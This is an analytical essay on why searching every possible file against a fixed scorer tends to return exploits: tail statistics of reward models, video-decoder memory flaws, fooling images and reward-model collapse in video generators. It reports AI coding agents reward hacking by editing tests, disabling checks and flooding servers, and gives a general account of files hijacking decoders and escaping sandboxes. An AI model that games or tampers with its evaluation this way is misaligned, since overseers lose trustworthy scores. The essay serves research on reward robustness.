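Most bad files correctly get low scores, but a few get very high ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this situation for answers to mathematics and programming problems, which are either right or wrong. Best-of-N returns a right answer only when the highest-scoring right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The result therefore depends on the upper tails of two score distributions, one for right answers and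 one for wrong answers.

Suppose that both follow bell curves. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly its mean plus its spread times √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. Right answers start with an advantage if their mean score is higher. But if wrong answers have the wider spread, their highest score rises faster as n grows, and eventually it catches up. Setting the two highest scores equal gives the number of candidates at which this happens:

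n* = exp((mean gap)² / (2 × (spread gap)²)).

For example, suppose that good candidates score 1 point more on average and bad ones have a spread that is 0.25 points wider. Then n* is e^8, or about 3,000 candidates (a search of about 12 bits). If the spread is only 0.1 points wider, n* is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21 candidates (about 72 bits). A modest difference in spread thus determines whether the problem appears in an experiment that takes an afternoon or only in a search too large for anyone ever to run by drawing candidates one at a time.

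The formula gives only a rough estimate of where the best wrong answer starts to score as high as the best right one, and accuracy may peak somewhat before or after that point. It also ignores how common each group is. Yano and colleagues account for this in a more exact version, where each group's highest score depends on how many of the n candidates belong to that group.

In the first example, the spread is 1 for good candidates and 1.25 for bad ones. If only one candidate in a million is bad, the crossing point moves from about 3,000 candidates to about 2.5 × 10^25. With spreads of 1 and 1.1, it moves from 5 × 10^21 to about 5 × 10^73. Rarity therefore protects well against searches of ordinary size, but it only postpones the crossing. Even 5 × 10^73 candidates correspond to a search of about 245 bits.

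In a search of the full list, the size of each group matters because, when scores are partly a matter of luck, a larger group has more chances of an extreme score. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve. There are 2^1,000,000 good videos with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and 2^700,000 bad files with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The good videos outnumber the bad files by 2^300,000 to one, but the best bad file wins with a score of about 1,231, against about 1,178 for the best good video. If there were only 2^600,000 bad files, their best would score about 1,140 and lose. A bell curve isn't reliable this far from the mean, but the example shows that a group with an enormous majority can still lose, and that a large enough majority can win.

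Gui and colleagues extend the result to a value V that varies continuously between a lower and an upper limit. They assume that errors follow a bell curve whose spread depends on V. As the search grows, the winner's V approaches the level at which errors have the widest spread. If that level is below average, a long enough search does worse than a random pick. This happens because, at a very high score s, a wider spread changes the exponent of the probability in proportion to s², while a higher value changes it only in proportion to s. However large the advantage in value, the effect of the spread is greater once s is high enough.

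In six of their simulated cases, errors were widest for the worst candidates, and in four of these the winner's value clearly fell before the search reached 512 candidates. The largest fall was about 1.9 spreads of V, which took the winner below the average value of a random pick. In one of the cases where the value fell, the score still put about 83% of pairs in the right order. An evaluator that compares two ordinary files well can therefore still choose badly from hundreds.

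The evidence from real reward models is mixed. Yano and colleagues used six of them to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. They report that right answers had the higher mean score in about 89% of cases. In about 71% of cases, right answers had the higher mean but wrong answers had the wider spread, so the formula predicts that best-of-N will eventually fail there. Yet with one of the smaller reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% with 32 candidates to 37.3% with 8,192. In the cases the researchers classed as reward hacking, where a longer search eventually does harm, its accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%.

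One explanation is that many crossing points lie beyond 8,192. On a set of school mathematics problems, n* is about 20 when calculated from the means and spreads reported for a reward model called RAMO, and about 10^17 for a larger Skywork model. Both figures are rough because the formula greatly magnifies rounding in its inputs. The bell curve is another likely explanation. RAMO's scores on these problems have a longer tail at the bottom than at the top, so a bell curve probably exaggerates how often very high scores occur.

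Gui and colleagues found even fewer problems in a public collection of answers to questions from five tests. In all but six of the 65 combinations of reward model and test they examined, the answers in the top eighth of the scores were no worse than average. All six exceptions came from one test, of Python programming. On that test, selecting answers with any of three reward models made results worse whenever there were two or more candidates, and lowered the share of correct programs by 8 to 17 percentage points. This is good evidence that current reward models seldom fail in small searches. But each question had only 32 answers, a search of 5 bits, so a flaw affecting one answer in a million would almost never have appeared.

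### When many files share the top score

The argument so far assumes that a single file has the highest score. If ratings stop at 10, however, an enormous number of files may tie for first place. If the machine picks among them at random, the chance that an exploit wins equals the share of exploits among the tied files, so the objection that good videos outnumber exploits becomes relevant.

Counting fixed bits, as for watchable files earlier, gives the size of each group. Let n now be the length of the file in bits. If an exploit fixes k bits and leaves the rest free, it accounts for 2^(n−k) files. If being a good video with a score of 10 fixes c bits, good videos account for 2^(n−c) files, and the exploits outnumber them by

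2^(n−k) / 2^(n−c) = 2^(c−k) to one.

If the exploit fixes k = 80,000 bits (ten kilobytes) and a good video fixes c = 1,000,000 bits (125 kilobytes), the random draw favors exploits by 2^920,000 to one, a number with about 277,000 digits. If c is smaller than k, the draw favors good videos instead. For example, if c is 50,000 and k is unchanged, it favors them by 2^30,000 to one. These values of k and c are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured either for a real evaluator.

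The calculation requires measuring k as the size of the smallest exploit that works, and c for the simplest video that earns a 10, not a typical one. Each group consists almost entirely of its least demanding members, because every extra fixed bit halves the number of files. Some video formats allow padding that the player ignores, so a very short animation followed by millions of meaningless bits would count as a good video if the evaluator gave it full marks. A rule that only long and detailed films can earn a 10 would raise c and so make an exploit more likely to win.

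The result also depends on the kind of exploit. A file that corrupts the scoring program may not need to show a picture, so its k could be small. A file that manipulates a viewer has to play properly, so it needs most of the bits that make any video watchable, plus the bits that do the manipulating. Good videos could easily outnumber these manipulative ones. The commenter's argument from complexity therefore works here when scores have a ceiling. If manipulating viewers takes more bits than pleasing them honestly, a random tie-break is more likely to pick an honest video than a manipulative one.

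The machine could instead break ties by going through the files in numerical order and keeping the first with a 10, which would be the one whose bits form the smallest number. The size of each group would then no longer determine the winner. Ties can also occur even if the scoring system sets no maximum. A computer that stores scores as 32-bit numbers can produce at most about 4.3 billion different scores, so on average at least 2^79,999,968 files share each one. This doesn't guarantee a tie for first place, but it makes a single winner much less likely than it would be with unlimited precision.

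### What counting can't establish

These calculations all assume that an exploit with a high enough score exists. If no setting of any k bits gives a file an undeserved 10, the number of such exploits is zero, not 2^(n−k). A longer list of files doesn't guarantee an exploit either, even if it contains every possible file, because an evaluator can be correct on all of them. For example, if the score is the share of bits that match one chosen film, only that film gets the maximum.

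Armstrong argues that the search space contains siren worlds by supposing that a superintelligent AI could design one. He supports this assumption by noting that the inspection criteria are much simpler than the worlds, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. A simple evaluator must give many different files the same score, but so must a perfect one, since many files are equally good. The danger arises only if the evaluator being used scores a bad file as high as the best honest videos, and that depends on how it scores those specific files.

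If someone constructs a single exploit that scores 9.8, we know without searching the list that an exhaustive search will return a file scoring at least 9.8, and that every honest video scoring below 9.8 will lose.

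## Files that attack the software doing the scoring

Security researchers have made many video files that interfere with the program playing them. If that program also calculates the score, or shares memory with the program that does, such a file might set its own score. An exhaustive search tries every possible file, so it would find one that succeeds if any exists.

Video files can attack the software that scores them because of compression. An uncompressed video is a list of pixel values, while a compressed one is more like a list of instructions, such as "copy a block of pixels from the previous frame, move it slightly and correct its colours". A program called a decoder carries out these instructions. H.264, the most popular video format, has an 800-page specification that covers only decoding.

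A file could get from there to a false score in four steps:

1. The decoder reads numbers from the file, such as the size of a frame or the length of a list, and uses them to decide where in memory to put the data that follows.
2. If the programmers forgot to check one of these numbers, an impossible value can make the decoder write past the end of the memory reserved for that data.
3. The memory beyond may hold the program's own data, including the location of the instructions it will run next. Overwriting this usually crashes the program, but the right values can change what it does.
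4. The altered program reports whatever score the file's data dictates. Overwriting the stored score would work too, without taking over the program.

A crash alone wouldn't win, because a program that has stopped normally reports no score.

### Flaws in real decoders

In *The Most Dangerous Codec in the World*, Vasquez, Checkoway and Shacham looked for such flaws with H26Forge, a tool they built. It generates random videos that follow the grammar of H.264 but contain values the specification forbids. These videos are hard to make by hand because changing one value changes how the decoder reads everything after it.

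Researchers played 67 batches of 100 videos on a real iPhone and a simulated one, and found two flaws in the phone's video driver, which is part of the kernel, the core of the operating system. One flaw put the kernel into an endless loop until the phone restarted. The other let a video overwrite some of the kernel's memory with values that the video partly controlled. Creating a video's preview picture could trigger either flaw before anyone pressed play. The researchers found a third flaw by studying the driver's code, and confirmed it with a video they built. Apple judged that two of the three might allow an app "to execute arbitrary code with kernel privileges."

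A single video crashed a helper process in the Firefox browser and made leftover memory contents appear on the screen. In the VLC player for Windows, the researchers found a memory error that might let an attacker run code. They also tested 15 Android phones, tablets and other devices, and found memory errors in decoding chips and drivers. They mostly chose older and cheaper devices, so the results don't show how common such flaws are in new ones. Apple, Mozilla and the makers of VLC have fixed the flaws reported to them.

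Real attackers use flaws like these. In a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Vasquez and colleagues discussed an earlier flaw in another Apple video driver that attackers had apparently used as part of an attack on Macs. They also listed 25 makers of decoding hardware and noted that each decoder has its own kernel driver.

The researchers didn't build complete attacks from the iPhone flaws they found. Operating systems randomise where code and data sit in memory, so an attacker would probably need another flaw that reveals the layout. An exhaustive search could succeed without that second flaw. Suppose a file works only if the memory layout happens to match the one it was built for, which occurs once in a billion attempts. If the list contains a trillion versions of the file that differ only in irrelevant bits, and the machine scores each one under a fresh layout, about a thousand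 of them will succeed.

### Fuzzing as a search over files

Security researchers already search for high-scoring files using a method called fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of randomly generated or altered files and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each file causes to run. They keep any file that reaches new code, alter it slightly and try again. Files therefore score highly by causing a crash or new behaviour, and the researchers are deliberately looking for exploits.

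Vasquez and colleagues' 6,700 iPhone videos amount to a search of only about 13 bits. The search succeeded because the base distribution was well chosen. Purely random bits would almost never have formed a playable video.

Other flaws go unnoticed in far larger searches. FFmpeg is a free video library that nearly every major video service uses, and researchers have fuzzed it with millions of files. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic AI model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's H.264 decoder. The decoder numbers the sections of each frame and reserves one number to mean "no section". If a frame has vastly more sections than a frame in any normal video, a real section can get the reserved number, and the decoder then writes outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be difficult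 to turn into a working attack.

A tiny file can trigger a flaw. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, a security report, describes an 83-byte video that makes another FFmpeg decoder write about 18,000 bytes outside its memory. The video is 664 bits long, far fewer than the 80,000 bits assumed in the earlier calculation about tied files. A file that set a score would need more bits than one that only corrupts memory, but it would still have nearly ten megabytes left to use.

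Carlini and colleagues' tests also give some idea of how often a crash can lead to control. They ran the model on about 7,000 entry points into many kinds of open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each on a five-step scale. The model produced 595 crashes on the two lowest steps and a handful on the next two. It reached the top step, complete control over which instructions the program runs next, on ten fully patched targets. Control was therefore much rarer than a crash, though the model was run only once on each entry point.

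Random search also does badly when a flaw needs an unusual sequence of operations. Claude Opus 4.6 found such a flaw in a library for GIF images. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026), tests that ran every line of the library's code could still have missed it.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a comparison of two methods on 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where a program breaks one of its own rules. Fuzzing with an AI model's help found none. When the same model read the code and tested its own guesses about what might go wrong, it found 11, and a newer model found 15. Memory of published bugs may have helped, but the newer model also found five of the nine bugs that no model could recall. Fuzzers have therefore found only some of the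 flaws that exist.

### The correct score and the reported score

An attack on the software matters only if the score is defined as the number the machine reports, not the formula's correct result. The reported number can then be far higher than any correct one. For example, average brightness runs from 0 to 255, but a file that takes control of the program can make it report about 3.4 × 10^38, the maximum of a common 32-bit number format. A separate computer could reject scores above 255, but the exploit could still report exactly 255 and tie with an all-white video.

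The correct brightness isn't always well defined, though. Vasquez and colleagues found that the same video can produce different pixels on different devices, especially if it breaks the rules of the format. Some decoders cover an error with a fixed colour, while others repeat part of an earlier frame. On several devices, a video could display a strip of pixels from the video decoded before it, although one chip maker said the output was only random dummy data. Anyone who wants a file to always get the same score therefore has to specify the decoder, its starting state and how it handles broken files.

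A file that takes over a real computer could also change the record of which file has the highest score so far. Unless somebody resets the computer between files, the first successful attack could determine the result of the whole search.

AI researchers call this kind of exploit reward tampering. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter distinguish it from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward without changing it. A flickering video that wins because the score measures change between frames is an example of gaming, while a file that overwrites its score is an example of tampering. As a real program open to tampering, they cite a version of Super Mario in which the right sequence of moves can run arbitrary code, which could in principle redefine the game's score.

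One experiment tested the idea in a small grid world containing rocks, diamonds and movable words that determine which of the two earns a reward. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks. A standard learning agent soon learned to push the words so that rocks earned the reward, and then collect rocks. Another agent, designed to judge its plans by the rule in force when it made them, left the words alone. It earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

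Like the stamp-collecting robot, a video machine of this design would judge each file by its predicted effects, so a file that corrupts the viewing log would not raise its score by doing so. But the design doesn't help if the file corrupts the computer making the prediction, and it does nothing to prevent gaming.

### AI agents that alter their tests

AI agents that write software have tampered with their scores. They usually earn those scores by passing automatic tests, which may be on the same computer as the code they are working on. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that recent models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by methods that included "modifying the tests or scoring code".

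The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, looked for such cases in its own records. Its main counts come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks in which agents fix real software bugs. Across 498 tasks, CAISI found that five models had edited the test files, o4-mini most often, in eight instances. None of the edits worked, because the grading system restores the original tests before it runs them. However, o4-mini gamed the unchanged tests on five tasks, passing them by disabling checks in the software or writing code that handled only the tested cases.

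Gaming was more common on a set of hacking tasks. Agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, and the grader checked for an effect such as the server no longer responding. Some agents instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. Hamin and Edelman report in CAISI's overview that at least 4.8% of all attempts on these tasks succeeded by cheating, compared with 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

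Cheating rates depend heavily on the model and the task. NIST's *Background* describes tests that researchers had made impossible to pass honestly, on which some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate yet among publicly tested models. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete, measured in human working time, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

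This evidence transfers only partly to video files. A coding agent can edit files and run commands as part of its job, whereas a video can do so only through a flaw in the software that reads it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents also reason explicitly about how to fool the grader, so they don't have to find an exploit by chance. Still, the agents show that a search far weaker than an exhaustive one can find ways to tamper when the scoring code is within reach.

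### Sandboxes, simple formats and proofs

The owners of a scoring machine can prevent a file from changing its own score by running the decoder in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. If the decoder can send only pixel values to a scorer outside the sandbox, a file that takes over the decoder can choose the pictures but can't set the score directly. Many files could show the same pictures without taking over the decoder.

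Sandboxes don't stop every attack, though. Browsers confine most of their media software, but Vasquez and colleagues point out that hardware decoding bypasses this protection. Carlini and colleagues' model combined four flaws into an attack that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. That attack could run code in the browser, which gives an attacker more options than a video file does.

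A simpler format leaves fewer places for flaws. If every file is a plain list of brightness values for frames of a fixed size, the decoder needs no lengths or instructions from the file. However, a file of the same size then holds a much shorter video. At 320 by 240 pixels, in black and white with one byte per pixel, ten megabytes holds 130 frames, or about five seconds.

The most thorough defence is a mathematical proof that no file can cause a memory error. A proof can cover every possible file, as the exhaustive search does, while fuzzing checks only a sample. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing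 open-source software, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise statements about what must never happen, then wrote proofs that a separate program checked. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (Hidden Errors in Software) reports a total of 239 entry points into the libraries. The work also exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, needed about 64 megabytes of input, so no ten-megabyte file could have triggered it.

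These proofs apply only to single-threaded programs for one family of processors, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only the model and the specification it was written for. The software underneath may still have flaws. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a memory error in the runtime system of Lean, the language used for the proof. To rule out these attacks completely, the owners would need guarantees for everything that handles the file, including the drivers and the decoding chip. They would also need to prove that the program calculates the right score, because a program without memory errors can still miscalculate it.

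## Files that fool a learned scoring model

A neural network that scores videos can give a worthless one the top score even if the software has no security flaws. The network learned from a limited set of examples, and its training did little to constrain its scores for files unlike them.

According to *Video Generation Models*, a survey by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), developers of video generators use learned evaluators, which may be biased, because reliable judgements of how a video develops over time are scarce.

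### Confident scores far from the training data

An image classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand classes is a simple example. For each class k it calculates a number z_k, and it converts these numbers into confidences:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_1000)).

The confidences always add up to 100%, so the classifier can't label a picture as none of the thousand things. If the number for "starfish" is 16 higher than every other number, the confidence in "starfish" is about 99.99%, whatever the picture shows.

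Training places the boundaries between classes so that they separate the training photographs. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, but the boundaries divide the whole space. An image can therefore lie deep inside the region the model labels starfish without being near any photograph of a starfish.

A reward model has a similar weakness. It is usually trained on pairs of videos, with the probability that a person prefers video A to video B modeled as 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)), where U_A and U_B are the videos' scores. Training adjusts the difference between the two scores in each pair. If no pair contained anything like television static, the model still gives static a score, but that score isn't based on anyone's preferences about static.

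High scores of this kind are easy to find because a network's calculation can be run backwards to find, for each pixel value in a frame, how much the score would change if that value rose slightly. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient. A program can move every value a little in the direction that raises the score, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

The method is powerful because a frame contains so many values. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every slope has the same size m, and the program changes each value by a small amount ε. If all the changes go in the favourable direction, the score rises by 150,528 × εm. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically changes by only √150,528 × εm, or about 388 × εm. A random search would need about 2^1,100 tries to get even a tenth of the full rise, whereas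 following the gradient gives the full rise in one step. Real slopes change as the frame changes, so in practice the program takes many small steps.

### The fooling images of 2014

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. They used AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, and a smaller network trained on handwritten digits.

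The main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's scores, not its gradient. The program kept the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random and scored the result with the network. If the new image scored higher than the current best for any class, it replaced that image.

In one version the program altered individual pixels, and the images looked like static. Within 50 generations, the digit network was at least 99.99% confident in such images for every digit. AlexNet was harder to fool this way, with a median confidence of only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although the search found images for 45 classes that it classified with at least 99% confidence.

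In the other version, the program evolved a small formula that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeated patterns. AlexNet's median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations. People wouldn't have recognised most of the images, but many contained some feature of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. When the researchers deleted some repeated elements, confidence often fell slightly. The network's confidence seems to have come from adding up evidence from parts of the picture, whether or not those parts formed a plausible whole.

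Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the images would be recognisable, since people had already used the same kind of formula to breed recognisable pictures by picking the ones they liked. A few of the evolved images did resemble their class. Gradient ascent, which follows the slopes upwards, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. Pixel-by-pixel evolution therefore failed on most of AlexNet's classes because that search was limited, not because high-scoring nonsense was rare.

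The argument about video files assumes that exploit files exist and that one of them outscores every honest file. The experiment supports the first premise better than the second. Confidence can't exceed 100%, and the median confidence for the patterned images was about the same as for real photographs, so an exhaustive search would probably have found photographs and nonsense images nearly tied at the top.

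Retraining on fooling images gave mixed results. The researchers added the images to the training data as a separate class, trained a new network and evolved new images against it. For networks trained on digits, 15 rounds of this made no difference. For networks trained on photographs, median confidence in the fooling images fell from 88% to 12% after one round, but the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures bred by people into the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the images, which doesn't protect against nonsense in another style.

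The other defence averaged the confidences of three different networks. Evolution still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the thousand classes. So separately trained networks share some flaws, but not all. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved against one of them, but both were at least 99% confident in only about 6%.

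### A video generator trained against a fixed score

The closest real counterpart of the thought experiment is *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), which trained Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, to earn high scores from a reward model that stayed fixed. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, working on a compressed form of the video. The reward model scored this compressed form partway through, which saves the computation needed to produce the finished pictures. The reward model had learned from pairs of videos in which one was better than the other.

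In the first run, the generator was trained only to raise its score, which rose to about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1 within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

In the second run, the researchers added an anchor, a part of the training objective that rewards the generator for still being able to reconstruct real videos. The decline was slower and took a different form:

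| | Step 0 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Motion | 68.06 | 54.17 | 27.78 |
| Picture quality | 67.91 | 67.07 | 64.23 |
| Consistency of the subject | 96.35 | 97.04 | 97.59 |
| Average score of 256 real videos | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Average score of 256 generated videos | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.781 |

The motion figure is the percentage of test videos that a program classes as moving. The values fit a drop from 49 to 20 of the 72 videos. Picture quality declined only a little, and the subject became more consistent from frame to frame, as it naturally does in a still video. Anyone who checked only those two measures could have missed the loss of motion.

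The last two rows are relevant to the second premise. On average, the reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones even before this training, and the gap roughly doubled as the generated videos stopped moving. But some real videos also scored highly, so these averages don't establish that a degenerate video outscored every real one.

The results with the anchor vary within the paper and are less clear than the collapse without it. In another comparison, 500 steps with a fixed reward hardly changed motion but lowered picture quality to about 60. A plot of 2,500 updates with the anchor shows no clear upward trend in the reward. Su and colleagues conclude that a fixed reward leads either to rapid exploitation or to little improvement.

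The researchers call the cause distributional escape. Within a few hundred updates, the generator's videos had left the region covered by the reward model's training data and gathered in an area where every video scored highly. In the reward model's features, real and generated videos formed almost completely separate groups, and only 1.3% of nearest neighbours came from the other group. The generated videos had also become more alike.

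Three aspects of the set-up let the generator exploit the reward model quickly. The compressed form is continuous, so tiny changes can move the score. The reward model scores the generator's output without a decoding step. The gradient's path is also short, because the reward model reads features from inside the generator's own network. This shared network weakens the parallel with a search for the best file under a fixed score. Training the generator can change the features that the reward model reads, so part of any rise may come from a change in the evaluator. The scores of real videos hardly moved, which suggests that this effect was small.

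Su and colleagues argue that the main problem was the lack of training data in the new region, not a generally inaccurate reward model. But accuracy also seems to have mattered in their experiments. They built four reward models from different layers of the generator, and the most accurate one picked the preferred video in 76% of new pairs. Training the generator against that model still led to mostly motionless videos, but the share that moved took 850 updates to fall below 30%, compared with 290 to 510 with the other three.

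### Retraining the evaluator along the way

The remedy, CORE, keeps retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos. It updates the reward model about ten times for each update of the generator. The reward model learns to score good real videos above both generated videos and bad real ones, such as those with unstable motion. Without the bad real videos, it would learn only to tell real videos from generated ones, and a dull but realistic video would score as well as a good one.

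Retraining wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers kept pushing the generator towards a fixed high score, motion first rose to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, and later fell to between 17 and 19. The full method therefore also changes the generator's goal. Its main term is

max(0, score of a matching real video − score of the generated video),

which the training tries to make as small as possible. Once the generated video scores as high as the real one, this term is zero and the generator gains nothing from a higher score. That happened in 44% of updates. Two anchors also keep the generator close to real videos.

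With CORE, the motion score was 86.7 after 600 steps, and the average over six quality measures rose from 81.4 for the original generator to 84.1. Picture quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4, and the subject became less consistent, partly because more videos moved. The appendix reports somewhat lower motion scores, 82 and 85, for runs of this kind. All these numbers come from automatic benchmarks, not human viewers. They are reasonable evidence that CORE avoids the collapse, but it does so partly by no longer searching for the highest score.

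### Which scores decay under long training

Other reward models fail with the same generator, some sooner than others. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trained Wan2.1 against several evaluators and tracked its score on VBench-2.0, a separate benchmark that combines many measures of video quality. Before this training, Wan2.1 scored 52.99.

Training against PickScore, a model of which images people prefer, soon lowered the generator's benchmark result far below that level, and its best checkpoint reached only 49.62. VideoAlign, a reward model built for videos, first raised the result to 53.55, but longer training lowered it again. The videos also became less varied, with the benchmark's diversity measure falling from 58.6 to 52.4 with VideoAlign and to 29.5 with PickScore. Some took on a visual style that wasn't in the prompt. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes similar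 symptoms in image generators trained for a reward: outputs that all look alike, repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. Repetition had also raised the scores of the fooling images in 2014.

The researchers' own method uses a general model that can answer questions about videos. Asking it only whether a video matched the prompt led to the same instability. They then asked separate questions about the prompt, the picture quality and the physics, and trained the generator to make the model's written explanations more probable. This raised the benchmark result to 55.38. Training with only one type of question left the generator worse than before, but the three together were harder to exploit. Human raters preferred the new videos in 29% of cases and the original generator's in 17%, with the rest tied.

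Even so, the method collapsed after about 3,000 steps. The published curves show the benchmark score, not the reward the generator was trained to maximise, so they aren't enough to fully distinguish exploitation from ordinary training instability. CORE's first experiment provides better evidence of exploitation, because the reward stayed high while video quality collapsed.

*Diffusion-DRF* also has a blind spot, because its evaluator uses only 10 of each video's 49 frames to save memory. When it used only two, the generator ended training at 50.83, well below its starting point. With ten evenly spaced frames and a known schedule, an exhaustive search could put anything in the other 39 without affecting the score.

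### Small changes to ordinary videos

A file can fool a network without looking strange. In *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval*, researchers used the gradients of three video search models to alter videos in up to 128 steps, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 255. They built each attack with ten search phrases and tested it with ten related ones.

In these test searches of 1,000 YouTube videos, a video came first about 4% to 5% of the time before the attack and 48%, 61% or 75% of the time after it, depending on the model. Saving the altered frames as JPEG images, which discards fine detail, reduced the post-attack figures only to 35%, 54% and 68%.

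These results assume the attacker has full access to the model. Attacks carried over well between two models with the same type of image encoder, where the share of first places in category searches rose from about 1% to 26%. Attacks built on the third model had almost no effect on the other two. The researchers didn't test any commercial platform, and they point out that platforms also use clicks, descriptions and transcripts.

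The experiment suggests a simple argument for the second premise. A network's highest-scoring honest video can win only if no small change to its pixels raises the score. Otherwise, the exhaustive search will prefer a nearly identical file that scores higher. But a winner of this kind would be harmless, since it would look like the honest video with faint noise.

In this experiment, the score kept rising as the file moved further from the original. Without the limit on changes, the altered videos came first in 67%, 87% and 94% of searches. An exhaustive search has no such limit either, so nothing restricts it to files that still look like good films.

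### How reliably current models judge what they see

The networks in these experiments are small by the standards of late 2026, so a much better evaluator might not have these flaws. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

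The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text.

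Many such mistakes aren't random, so asking the evaluator several times won't reliably remove them. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes tests in which models had to click on objects in a picture and repeated 64% to 83% of their errors on a second attempt. In another test, comparing two answers from GPT-6.1 exposed only 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing its answers with those of a different model exposed 14.

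A second model helps, but different models also make the same mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analyses 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles. On puzzles where at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. This fits the 2014 result that evolution could still fool three networks at once.

None of these tests involved a search for high scores. A model that miscounts coffee mugs won't necessarily give static a 10, and the exam's questions came from ordinary situations, not from files chosen to mislead. But the results do rule out an evaluator that sees whatever a person sees. A search can also exploit repeatable errors, because a file that benefits from one will benefit again each time the machine scores it.

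### From a local search to the whole list

The training experiments are local searches. Each starts from a generator that makes reasonable videos and changes it in small steps, so it explores only a small neighbourhood of the possible files. Degenerate videos came to score highest after 20 to a few thousand updates. An exhaustive search under the same score might find a different kind of winner.

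The highest-scoring file could even be a good film with an added pattern. But unlike an exploit that fits into a few kilobytes, a pattern that fools a network can use every pixel, and changing a pixel to raise the score limits how well it can serve the film. Altered videos ranked higher when there was no limit on the changes, which suggests that the highest-scoring file wouldn't be a good film. However, the experiment only compared altered versions of existing videos and didn't search for the highest-scoring file.

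However, limited evidence suggests that larger evaluators may be harder to fool. In *Diffusion-DRF*, the benchmark result rose from 53.10 with a one-billion-parameter evaluator to 53.72 with three billion and 55.38 with seven billion, the largest tested. Larger reward models for text also allowed more search before quality fell. If this trend continued, a generator might train very long against a much larger evaluator without producing frozen or patterned videos.

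That result would be useful to engineers, but it wouldn't show what an exhaustive search would return. The number of updates before a collapse depends on how far the nearest exploits are from ordinary videos and how easily the gradient leads to them. A larger evaluator could move every exploit out of a generator's reach and still give one of them its highest score. An exhaustive search would then return that exploit.

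## Files that manipulate or harm the viewer

Replacing the scoring network with a human viewer gets rid of many degenerate outputs, because a person wouldn't give television static a 10. But people also respond to flattery, fear and false promises, and flashing pictures make some of them ill. A search that scores files by a viewer's response favours any file that produces that response, however it does so.

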